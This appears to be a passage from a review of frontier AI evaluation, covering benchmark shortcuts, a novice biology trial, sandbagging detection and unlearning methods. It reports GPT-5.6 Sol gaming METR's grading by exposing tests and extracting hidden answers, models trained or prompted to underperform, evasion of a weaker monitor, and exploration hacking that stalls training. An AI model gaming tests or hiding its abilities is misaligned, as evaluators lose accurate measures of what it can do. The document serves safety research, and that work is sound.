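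The table shows how O'Brien and colleagues' own models scored on these shortcut questions and on the robust set, which leaves them out, in per cent. (Other results in the same paper differ by up to a point.)

| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

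The strong filter appears to remove slightly more knowledge than the weak one on the full test, but slightly less on the robust set. A developer could therefore choose a different filter depending on which questions were in the test.

The robust set may be slightly too strict. In some shortcut questions, one option is a true statement about viruses, and a model that recognises it has used knowledge of biology, even without seeing the question. Filtering also lowered scores on the shortcut questions by 17 to 24 points, which would be hard to explain if they required only test-taking skill.

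Cheating causes a similar problem in longer tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time, based on how long the task takes people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

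METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several of the longest tasks then had no data.

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the estimate too low, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other test results and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI supplied those other results and had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

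### Trials with people

A knowledge test doesn't measure how much a model would help someone in a laboratory, even if the score is accurate. Leading models already beat experts on some written tests of laboratory troubleshooting, but laboratory work also takes manual skill, and a beginner may not notice when the model is wrong.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised controlled trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to work on five tasks, which included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that carries genes into cells. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.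 The staff who judged the results did not know which group each person was in.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference of one person is not statistically significant.

On individual tasks, the results slightly favored the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through nearly every task, even those that few people finished. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could moderately reduce the chance of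 success or more than double it.

The trial was too small for a firmer answer because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result therefore can't rule out a substantial benefit.

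Weak elicitation may also have contributed. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image of their work to a model. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture, so heavier use alone would probably not have helped much.

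The trial can't show what later models would do, because its upper limit of 2.62 applies only to the models and users it tested. Most of those models were available by June 2025. GPT-5 was added only in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Later models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and beginners may become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, especially for models connected to specialised laboratory software.

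The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and it split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. Someone working alone would have to manage all of that, with or without AI. Trials like this also take so long that their results are soon out of date. When Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the newest model they had tested was already six months old.

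## Models that score below their ability

A weak prompt or a low token cap can unintentionally lower a model's score. A model is sandbagging when it scores below its real ability by its own choice, or because someone trained or told it to. A sandbagging model looks like a weak one to an evaluator, so a developer who has just tried to remove a capability could mistake the low score for evidence that the removal worked.

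### Instructions, training and the model's own aims

The simplest reason a model scores below its ability is that the prompt tells it to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were tested on MMLU and then told to hit particular scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions underperformed more readily when asked. An evaluator who controls the whole prompt can rule out this cause by removing any such instruction.

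A developer can also train a model to do badly on certain tests, which leaves no instruction to find. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on synthetic data to hide chosen capabilities, and the effect carried over to the WMDP benchmark. They could also make models aim for a specific score. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) suggest that a shallow attempt at unlearning, or training that removes only open refusals, might accidentally leave a model that still has the capability but underperforms.

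Finally, a model might underperform because a high score would conflict with its goal. Researchers usually have to supply the goal. In *Propensities Please* (2026), the system prompt gives the model the goal of helping as many users as possible and warns that developers retrain models that score high on dangerous-capability tests. The model then answers harmless questions, with or without a note presenting them as such a test. If it scores lower with the note, it is sandbagging. But the prompt also tells the model to underperform, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the goal from that of the instruction.

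### Scores below chance

Neuropsychologists have long used multiple-choice tests to catch people who fake memory loss. Someone who guesses on 100 four-choice questions gets about 25 right, and has about a 1% chance of getting 15 or fewer. A much lower score means the person knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

The method works less well on language models. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports the same pattern in Llama-3-8B. But a larger model can score below chance. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) prompted the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to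 underperform, and it scored 6.5% on school science questions.

A score far below chance is good evidence of sandbagging, but a score at or above chance doesn't rule it out, because a model that imitates a weaker one makes ordinary mistakes and gets an ordinary low score.

### Password-locked models

To test ways of finding hidden capabilities, researchers need models that they know have one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned a model to give a strong model's answer when the prompt contained a password, and a weak model's answer to the same sort of question when it didn't. An evaluator without the password sees only the weak performance, but the researchers can use the password to measure the hidden ability.

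Such a model is called a model organism, meaning a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can test methods for detecting it. Greenblatt and colleagues locked a 7-billion-parameter coding model so that it imitated a 1-billion-parameter one, and did the same for mathematics, general knowledge and finding errors in code. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without the password.

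For tasks with long answers, a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter carries much less information than a program. Unlocking one capability also tended to unlock others, even those locked with a different password.

Training on poor examples worked less well. When the locked models were trained on answers from an older, weaker model, they outperformed that model but did not reach their full performance, however many examples they saw.

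### Steering against fine-tuning

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared three ways of recovering hidden performance: prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's activations as it runs but not its parameters. It tested them on password-locked models and on a harder version that also used circuit breaking, which scrambles internal activity. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden performance, though only fine-tuning worked for writing code, and steering failed.

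Le and colleagues thought the problem lay in how the steering was done. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount to the activations in some direction. Their method, reference-grafting, sets the position along that direction to an exact value:

h_new = h − (h·v)v + t·v

Here h is the activation, and v is the model's average activation when it answered properly minus its average when it underperformed, scaled to length 1. The activation's current position along v is h·v, and the target t is its average position when the model answered properly.

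In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the position was −28 with the lock on and +68 with it off. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose steeply. A push that stops before this point barely raises accuracy, which would explain the earlier failures.

Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting at a few selected layers recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy, while fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. On three of the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, grafting recovered 99%, 94% and 44%.

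But grafting needs a few examples of the model answering properly, and Le and colleagues got them by using the password, which a real evaluator would not have. Without any use of the password, grafting recovered only about 28% of the gap. The examples can come from a harmless subject, since a direction found on school science questions also recovered hidden answers about hazardous biology. But they must come from the same kind of sandbagging, since a direction taken from a model that was told to underperform recovered about 0% in a model that was trained to underperform. Fine-tuning instead needs correct answers, which the evaluator already has for most multiple-choice tests.

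The method failed on circuit-broken models. Grafting slightly lowered performance on the ones Le and colleagues built themselves, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the gap. On the released circuit-broken model, grafting appeared to recover 89% when they scored only the answer letter. But much of the model's text was incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

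Niyigaba and colleagues looked for sandbagging in the attention heads. They linked heads whose activity rose and fell together across questions and sorted them into groups. When they prompted four models to underperform, the number of links within groups fell under all four grouping methods they used. Switching off the heads that had lost the most links raised the sandbagged scores and lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly.

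They also tried several methods on Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Base" is the text predictor, and "chat" is the version trained to follow instructions.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
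| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Training adjustments to selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the password-locked models, prompting did far better than fine-tuning, contrary to what most earlier work would suggest. A likely reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on few examples, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. No method did best on all four models, so an evaluator should try several and keep the highest score.

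### The auditing game

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) notes that people usually test a detector by building one sandbagging model and checking whether the detector can tell it from an honest one. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, set a harder test in December 2025.

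A red team of three or four people prepared five models. A blue team of the same size had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 points higher on at least one test when given its password. A model that wasn't sandbagging could score no more than 5 points below the model it was made from. The red team could also give any model odd behaviors to make it look suspicious.

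In a practice round with simple models, the blue team identified one of two sandbagging models and had no false positives. The table shows the blue team's confidence, in per cent, that each model in the final round was sandbagging. The team could study and prompt the models in phase one, and could also train them in phase two.

| Model | What the red team had made | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
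| Cedar | Sandbagger; imitates a weaker model on many tests | 25 | 96 |
| Oak | Sandbagger, but only on hacking puzzles; overuses double negatives | 93 | 49 |
| Baobab | Innocent; overuses double negatives | 92 | 92 |
| Maple | Innocent; sometimes switches language while reasoning | 91 | 49 |
| Yew | Innocent; a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95 | 95 |

After 160 person-hours in phase one, the blue team judged one of the five models correctly. It accused all three models that were not sandbagging and named Cedar, which was sandbagging, as the only one fit for release. Its correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because the team was most confident about a test on which Oak was not sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated its confidence somewhat, since the rules required at least 90% confidence to call a model a sandbagger.

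Reading transcripts did not expose Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter model, because the red team had trained it to reproduce the word probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter model, so it made the kinds of mistake a weaker model makes. Models that were performing at their true ability often looked suspicious. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts treated its score of 49.9% as suspicious because it was so close to half. Yew was the same model as the blue team's trusted reference, but padding made it look larger, so the team expected it to score higher.

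The blue team also tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, to see whether any raised scores unexpectedly. Many raised Cedar's scores no more than they raised the scores of models that were not underperforming.

Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, did better. Their readings were high for Cedar on many tests, but they were also high whenever Baobab or Oak used a double negative, as the red team had planned. The blue team had no good way to check the probes and mostly disregarded them.

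In phase two, the blue team had 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It repeatedly trained a suspect model on one transcript of a Claude model solving a task from the test, then checked whether the suspect's score on the whole test jumped. Cedar's scores rose above the level that its password unlocked, so the team correctly identified it. The team also correctly cleared Maple. It wrongly cleared Oak, because it had no time to train on the hacking puzzles and training on other tests did not raise Oak's score on them. In the end, two of its five verdicts were correct, and two of the three innocent models were still accused.

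When Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on one solved hacking puzzle, its score rose by about 35 points. The password raises Oak's score by only 13 points, so a gain from training does not measure how much a model was deliberately underperforming. Training also raised the scores of models that were not doing so. Baobab improved by 10 points on hard science questions, and most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe by copying the demonstrated moves against an opponent that always played the same way.

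Identifying sandbagging models is therefore harder than getting them to stop. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to distinguish the two kinds of gain, and can train every model and use the higher score.

Noise injection was also disappointing. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that random changes to a sandbagging model's parameters often raise its score, and called this a reliable signal. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that noise multiplied accuracy by an average of 1.09 where Cedar and Oak were sandbagging and 1.04 where they were not. The factor was about 2 in models that had only been told to underperform, so the signal seems to depend heavily on how the sandbagging came about.

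Taylor and colleagues give several reasons for caution about their results. Ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate error rates, and both sandbaggers in the final round came from the same base model. All the tests had clear correct answers. The red team also directly trained the sandbaggers to underperform. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might have to reason about when to do it, which could make it easier to detect, or it might resist training better than a password-locked model does. The false accusations also call for caution, because the red team had designed two of the innocent models to attract suspicion.

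### Why correct answers work, and when they may not

A password lock controls when a model uses a skill but leaves the skill in place. Training the model on a correct answer can quickly undo the lock. If a model's score on a whole programming test jumps after training on one solved problem, most of the skill must have been there already, because one problem cannot teach a model to program. The sharp threshold that Le and colleagues found fits this explanation.

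The method depends on correct answers to the task in question. Open-ended research may have none, and a model's hidden ability may exceed that of the people writing the examples. Oak showed that answers to other tasks are a poor substitute. Taylor and colleagues add that a model could, in principle, perform well whenever it recognises that it is being trained and keep sandbagging the rest of the time.

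Without correct answers, an evaluator can turn to reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score what the model produces. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at a task and the training program calculates for each one

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Attempts with a positive A become more likely. If all the scores are equal, there is nothing to learn from. With eight attempts per task and a success rate of one in a thousand, fewer than 1% of groups contain a success. A model that almost never shows the rewarded behaviour can therefore keep training from reinforcing it, which researchers call exploration hacking.

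In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained 14-billion-parameter models to score below their ability. One model learned to answer WMDP biology questions wrongly, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 25% to over 50%. Another learned to always pick the shortest answer, and reinforcement learning did not raise its accuracy, even in a version that followed the rule only 80% of the time. A model that follows a fixed rule gives nearly the same answer on every attempt at a question, so the scores hardly differ and training has little to reinforce.

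A third model underperformed only when a tag marked the question as part of an evaluation. It entered vague queries into its search tool, such as "biology studies" instead of a virus's name. During reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose on untagged questions and fell on tagged ones, although the model was rewarded for correct answers to both.

Training on correct examples still restored this model's biology score within ten steps. A model that hid its coding ability took about 100 steps. Jang and colleagues trained it on examples from a smaller model, which they had filtered for quality. Weak models can therefore supply usable examples if someone can check the answers.

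In OpenAI's worst-case study, reinforcement learning barely improved gpt-oss at computer hacking. A lack of ability explains this better than exploration hacking does, because training on a stronger model's solutions had not helped much either.

Jang and colleagues could also distinguish their models from ones that were simply weak, using a second language model that saw only the final answers. They expected this because their models reasoned explicitly about underperforming and had been narrowly fine-tuned. Cedar, which had learned to imitate a weaker model without such reasoning, was much harder to detect.

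### What real models have done

Current models have several of the abilities that sandbagging requires, such as telling a test from real use. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could follow instructions to underperform on machine-learning experiments without a weaker monitoring model rating its behavior as very suspicious.

*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they believe they are being evaluated, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. The paper also found cases in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it intended to underperform, but then failed to do so.

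Awareness alone does not give a model a reason to score low. When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests, it raised its score.

Jang and colleagues also looked for signs of exploration hacking in frontier models not trained to do it. Given enough information about their training, some models reasoned explicitly about holding back, and did so more often when they found the information in their environment than when they were given it in the system prompt. The models could work out a strategy but were less inclined to act on it. Niyigaba and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which models did underperform without being explicitly told to, also in scenarios built for the purpose.

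Outside such scenarios, the known cases look less deliberate. Greenblatt and colleagues mention 2022 research in which some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. A tester could underestimate those models, but nothing suggests they were pursuing an aim. None of the studies above found a model in ordinary use that hid a dangerous capability from its developer for reasons of its own.

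Taylor and colleagues think that today's models probably could not sandbag undetected without special training, but they are not certain. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence for this, because a model that sandbagged as well as Cedar would leave nothing suspicious in its transcripts.

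## Removing a capability from a trained model

A developer who finds an unwanted capability in a finished model could filter the training data and pretrain again, but pretraining is the most expensive stage of training. Unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning that changes the existing model instead, and in most published experiments it takes a few hundred steps or fewer.

Researchers also use "unlearning" to mean removing specific training data, as when a company may have to remove one customer's records from a model. Ideally, the result is the model that the company would have got by training without those records. To remove a capability, the developer instead starts from a sample of text on the subject, and the effect has to spread to facts that the sample doesn't contain. Li and colleagues, for example, tested their unlearning method on WMDP without using any of its questions in training.

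### A forget term and a retain term

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compare twelve methods in a benchmark study that they first released in October 2025. They write the general aim of unlearning as minimising

ℓ_f(θ; D_f) + λ · ℓ_r(θ; D_r)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, D_f for the forget set and D_r for the retain set. The forget term, ℓ_f, falls as the model gets worse on D_f, and the retain term, ℓ_r, which is weighted by λ, rises as the model gets worse on D_r.

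Suppose a developer wants a model to forget Norway but remember Sweden. The model gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.9 as the capital of Norway, and "Stockholm" the same probability as the capital of Sweden. The forget term is the logarithm of the probability of "Oslo" (−0.11), and the retain term is the ordinary loss on "Stockholm" (0.11). One possible change to the parameters would lower "Oslo" to 0.01 but also lower "Stockholm" to 0.5. The forget term would fall to −4.61 and the retain term would rise to 0.69. With a weight of λ = 1 on the retain term, the sum drops from 0 to −3.91, so training strongly favors the change. With λ = 10, the sum rises from 0.95 to 2.33, so training favors a change that does less harm to what the model knows about Sweden.

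The choice of retain text matters as much as λ. Li and colleagues collected general biology papers as a retain set but got better results with Wikipedia articles, because the biology papers were close enough to the forget domain to reteach the model some of the removed knowledge. With Wikipedia articles, however, the retain term does little to protect the model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) had trouble with forget and retain texts that differed in style as well as subject. They suspect their methods met the training objective by using the difference in style, without lowering the WMDP score. They solved this by having a language model turn both sets of texts into questions and answers, so that the sets differed mainly in subject.

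### Raising the loss on forget text

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which raises the loss on forget text by moving each parameter along its gradient instead of against it. It needs no other data and may change any parameter. But loss has no upper limit, so training keeps raising it long after the model has stopped predicting the text well, and the model often ends up producing nonsense. A variant, gradient difference (GradDiff), adds a retain term to limit the damage.

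Lee and colleagues tried using GradDiff to remove Korean from a 100-million-parameter model that had learned English and Korean. In 100 steps, the loss on Korean text rose from 3.5 to 35, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 5.08. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.5, so the unlearned model did far worse than guessing because it confidently predicted the wrong tokens. MaxEnt, which trains the model toward equal probabilities, raised the Korean loss only to 12.4 and did less damage to English.

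Negative preference optimization (NPO) builds a brake into the forget term. It adapts a technique for training chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers, and treats everything in the forget set as a worse answer. Its forget term simplifies to

ℓ_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β)

where r is the probability the model now gives to an answer, divided by the probability the original model gave it, and β is a constant. The term can't fall below zero. Compared with gradient ascent, NPO pushes on each answer with a relative force of

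2r^β / (1 + r^β)

The force is 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.18 once the answer is a ten-billionth as likely as before. A 50-token answer reaches that point when each token is, on average, 63% as likely as it was. With β = 0.01, the force at the same point is still 0.89. Fan and colleagues chose β from the range between these two values. They also tested SimNPO, which drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer.

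NPO doesn't always prevent collapse. After Fan and colleagues applied it to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the model answered a question about viruses by repeating "@nate" over and over.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), explains that high loss on a subject is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Gradient ascent raises the loss by moving the parameters in a new direction, not by reversing the original training, and it leaves most of the model's internal representations of the subject intact.

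### Scrambling internal activity

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) changes the model's activations on forget text instead of training on its predictions. It minimises

‖M(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · ‖M(x_r) − M₀(x_r)‖²

M(x) is the list of activations at a chosen layer when the model processes text x, and M₀(x) is the same list in the original model. The vector u has length 1 and a fixed random direction, and c scales it. The first part pulls the activations on forget text, x_f, toward a single meaningless point, cu. The second part, weighted by α, keeps the activations on retain text, x_r, close to their values in the original model.

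In an invented example with two activations, forget text produces (3, 4), u is (0.8, 0.6) and c is 10, so the target is (8, 6). The first part of the loss starts at 5² + 2² = 29 and falls toward zero as the activations approach the target. If training also shifts the activations on some retain text from (1, 2) to (2, 2), the second part adds α × 1. After training, the later layers receive much the same input as before on most subjects, but useless input on the forget domain.

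*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) suggests that RMU works when the scale c is larger than the usual length of the activations on forget text, which is 5 in this example. The paper also proposes a version of RMU that automatically adjusts c to that length.

RMU developed from a March 2024 method by Li and colleagues that calculated a direction instead of choosing one at random. They subtracted the model's activations for "You are an expert at" a hazardous topic from those for "You are a novice at" the same topic. They expected this to be more precise than a generic direction, but the version that became standard uses a random one.

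The early version worked well on multiple-choice questions. It lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Bio score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to chance, but its MMLU score only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The best of three older methods lowered WMDP-Bio to 45.2% and MMLU to 53.7%. The team changed only three layers of each model, which saved enough memory to repeat the test on the larger Yi-34B. Its WMDP-Bio score fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, and its MMLU score from 72.9% to 69.0%.

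RMU can damage other subjects because it disturbs the activations as a whole, including parts that represent something useful. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes this criticism and calls for methods that change only selected features. The damage also varies a lot between experiments. On the bilingual model, RMU was the worst of the three methods Lee and colleagues tried. Even its mildest setting raised the English loss from 4.94 to 5.46, while raising the Korean loss only to 7.3.

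Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, has no fixed target. It lowers the cosine similarity between the new activations, h, and the original ones, h₀:

cos(h, h₀) = (h · h₀) / (‖h‖ ‖h₀‖)

The similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Changing (3, 4) to (−4, 3) brings the similarity with the original to 0, and so does changing it to (−40, 30), because the formula ignores length. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) reports that the vector's length often rises sharply in practice.

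Developers can apply circuit breaking to examples of harmful answers as well as to papers from the domain the model should forget. The retain data in the original work included refusals so that the model would still decline requests normally. Leaving them out made the protection somewhat stronger but reduced the model's general abilities. O'Brien and colleagues found that the protection is easy to lose.

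### Training against a simulated attacker

Latent adversarial training (LAT) prepares a model for attempts to bring the capability back. At each step, the training algorithm searches for a small change to the activations that would restore the unwanted answer, then trains the model to withhold the answer despite that change. Developers can combine LAT with RMU, but in the benchmark study the combination resisted attacks no better overall than RMU alone. Fan and colleagues think LAT protects the model only against changes similar to those used in training.

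Tamper-resistance training (TAR), introduced in 2024, simulates fine-tuning attacks instead. It trains a copy of the model on forget text, as an attacker would, and measures how much of the capability returns. It then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would recover less. TAR also trains on retain text, because otherwise the model could resist fine-tuning by becoming useless at everything. TAR needs more compute than RMU because it runs many small fine-tuning attacks.

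TAR may fail against attacks that differ from the simulated ones. Lee and colleagues point out that a few attacks in TAR's own evaluation fully restored the capability. They also tried to include TAR in their comparison but found no settings that kept the model reasonably capable in the time they had.

### Editing components directly

Some methods look for the parts of the network that store knowledge of the subject and change only those. The developer runs forget and retain text through the model, finds the parameters or neurons that matter more for the forget text than for the retain text, and weakens or deletes them.

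SSD, one of the older methods in Li and colleagues' comparison, edits the parameters that matter most for the knowledge to be removed. It lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Bio score by only 10 points, to 55.2%, but lowered its MMLU score by 17 points. This would be expected if the parameters that matter for hazardous biology also matter for much else. According to Shankar and colleagues, localised edits rest on the assumption that the knowledge can be cleanly isolated, which is only approximately true in large models. Gradient routing avoids this problem by confining the knowledge to chosen parameters from the start of training.

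A developer can also edit activations through a sparse autoencoder, the type of network that Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) fixes selected features at chosen values while the model runs. This edit is easier to interpret than RMU's changes to the weights because people can inspect the features. But if the edit takes place only while the model runs, someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

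### What else the model loses

Most studies of unlearning measure success with multiple-choice questions, which can hide serious damage. Fan and colleagues therefore also asked their models to write answers. They applied each of the twelve methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 125 steps, with text on biosecurity as the forget set. They then used another language model to judge whether each written answer implied the correct one. The table gives the percentage of WMDP answers judged to imply the correct one.

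| Method | How it works | Correct written answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 70 |
| GradDiff | Raises the loss on forget text | 3 |
| NPO | Raises the loss, with a brake | 2 |
| SimNPO | NPO without the original model as reference | 0 |
| NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM | NPO with protection against later fine-tuning | 0 |
| RMU | Moves activations to a random point | 16 |
| Circuit breaking | Turns activations away from their original direction | 18 |
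| RMU+LAT | RMU with simulated changes to activations | 21 |
| TAR | RMU with simulated fine-tuning | 0 |
| ELM | Imitates the model's answers when told to be a novice | 38 |
| DPO | Trains the model to prefer a refusal to the answer | 24 |
| IDK+AP | Trains the model to give a fixed refusal | 7 |

Two other judge models produced nearly the same ranking, so the differences probably don't depend on the choice of judge. But a score of 0 can mean either that the model lost its knowledge of the subject or that it can no longer write an answer to any question.

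On WMDP's multiple-choice questions, the model scored 28% after NPO and 27% after RMU, but the probabilities behind those scores were very different. NPO pushed the probabilities of all four answer letters down to similarly low values and left malformed text as the most likely output. RMU changed how the letters ranked by probability but otherwise kept the probabilities closer to those of the original model.

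Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5, a 14-billion-parameter model. The scores are percentages. GSM8K and MathQA both test mathematics, but only MathQA is multiple-choice. IFEval tests whether a model can follow instructions.

| Test | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, multiple choice | 36 | 32 |
| WMDP, written answers | 28 | 34 |
| MMLU | 72 | 76 |
| MathQA | 51 | 53 |
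| GSM8K | 0 | 90 |
| IFEval | 14 | 45 |

The NPO model could no longer write out the solution to a single GSM8K problem, even though NPO and RMU looked about equally good on WMDP, MMLU and MathQA. The study lists no scores for the unmodified Qwen model, so RMU may also have done considerable damage, especially to instruction-following.

Fan and colleagues judge that RMU best balances removing hazardous knowledge with retaining other abilities. TAR is more resistant to attack than RMU but did markedly worse on tests that require written answers. DPO kept mathematics and instruction-following close to their original levels but left more of the hazardous knowledge accessible. IDK+AP, which was stricter about refusing, did worst overall, though a short period of DPO beforehand reduced the damage.

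Other benchmarks test whether a model can forget particular content. TOFU uses facts about invented authors, and MUSE uses news articles and books. Researchers first teach a model this material by fine-tuning it, then apply unlearning. Fan and colleagues found that the fine-tuning already made models much worse at following instructions, which makes it hard to tell how much damage unlearning adds. Shankar and colleagues conclude that TOFU, MUSE, WMDP and RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, are good at detecting suppression but can't be used to confirm that knowledge is gone.

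Unlearning can also damage a subject that seems unrelated to the forget set. Models represent more things than they have separate directions for, so the representations of two people, brands or medical concepts may overlap. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu et al., 2026) shows that an attacker could exploit this overlap when a company accepts requests to remove information. The attacker requests the removal of permitted items, called proxies, whose representations overlap with that of a protected item. The company checks only that the model has forgotten the proxies, so it doesn't notice that the model now gives wrong answers about the protected item.

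Li, Zhu and colleagues find such overlaps by comparing the activations for two items at every layer, after correcting for directions that all items share. They count the items as overlapping if the cosine similarity reaches 0.9 at any layer. Their defence uses the same test before unlearning to predict which protected items are at risk. After unlearning, it separates the overlapping representations and restores the protected items while keeping the items chosen for removal suppressed. They report that this recovered most of the lost knowledge in three subject areas and two model families. A developer removing dangerous biology knowledge could run a similar check on the medical concepts it wants to keep. However, the defence was designed for individual items, and a whole subject has far more possible overlaps.

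### Copying the unlearned model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Companies often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models. For each position in the text, the student minimises

Σ p_T(v) · log(p_T(v) / p_S(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give it. The result is zero when the two agree completely.

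Lee and colleagues used distillation to test whether a model that behaves as if it lacks a capability really lacks it. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and another, the ideal model, on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the ideal model's outputs on both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model still learned it much faster than the ideal model. A randomly initialized model trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the ideal model did. The team found the same pattern in a 300-million-parameter model when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

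The difference comes from the initial parameters. A student that starts with random parameters can learn only what the teacher's outputs convey. If the teacher's predictions on Korean text are uninformative, the student learns almost no Korean from them, even if the teacher still has the knowledge in its parameters. The bilingual model already had Korean in its own parameters, and training it to copy another model's outputs changed its behavior without removing that knowledge.

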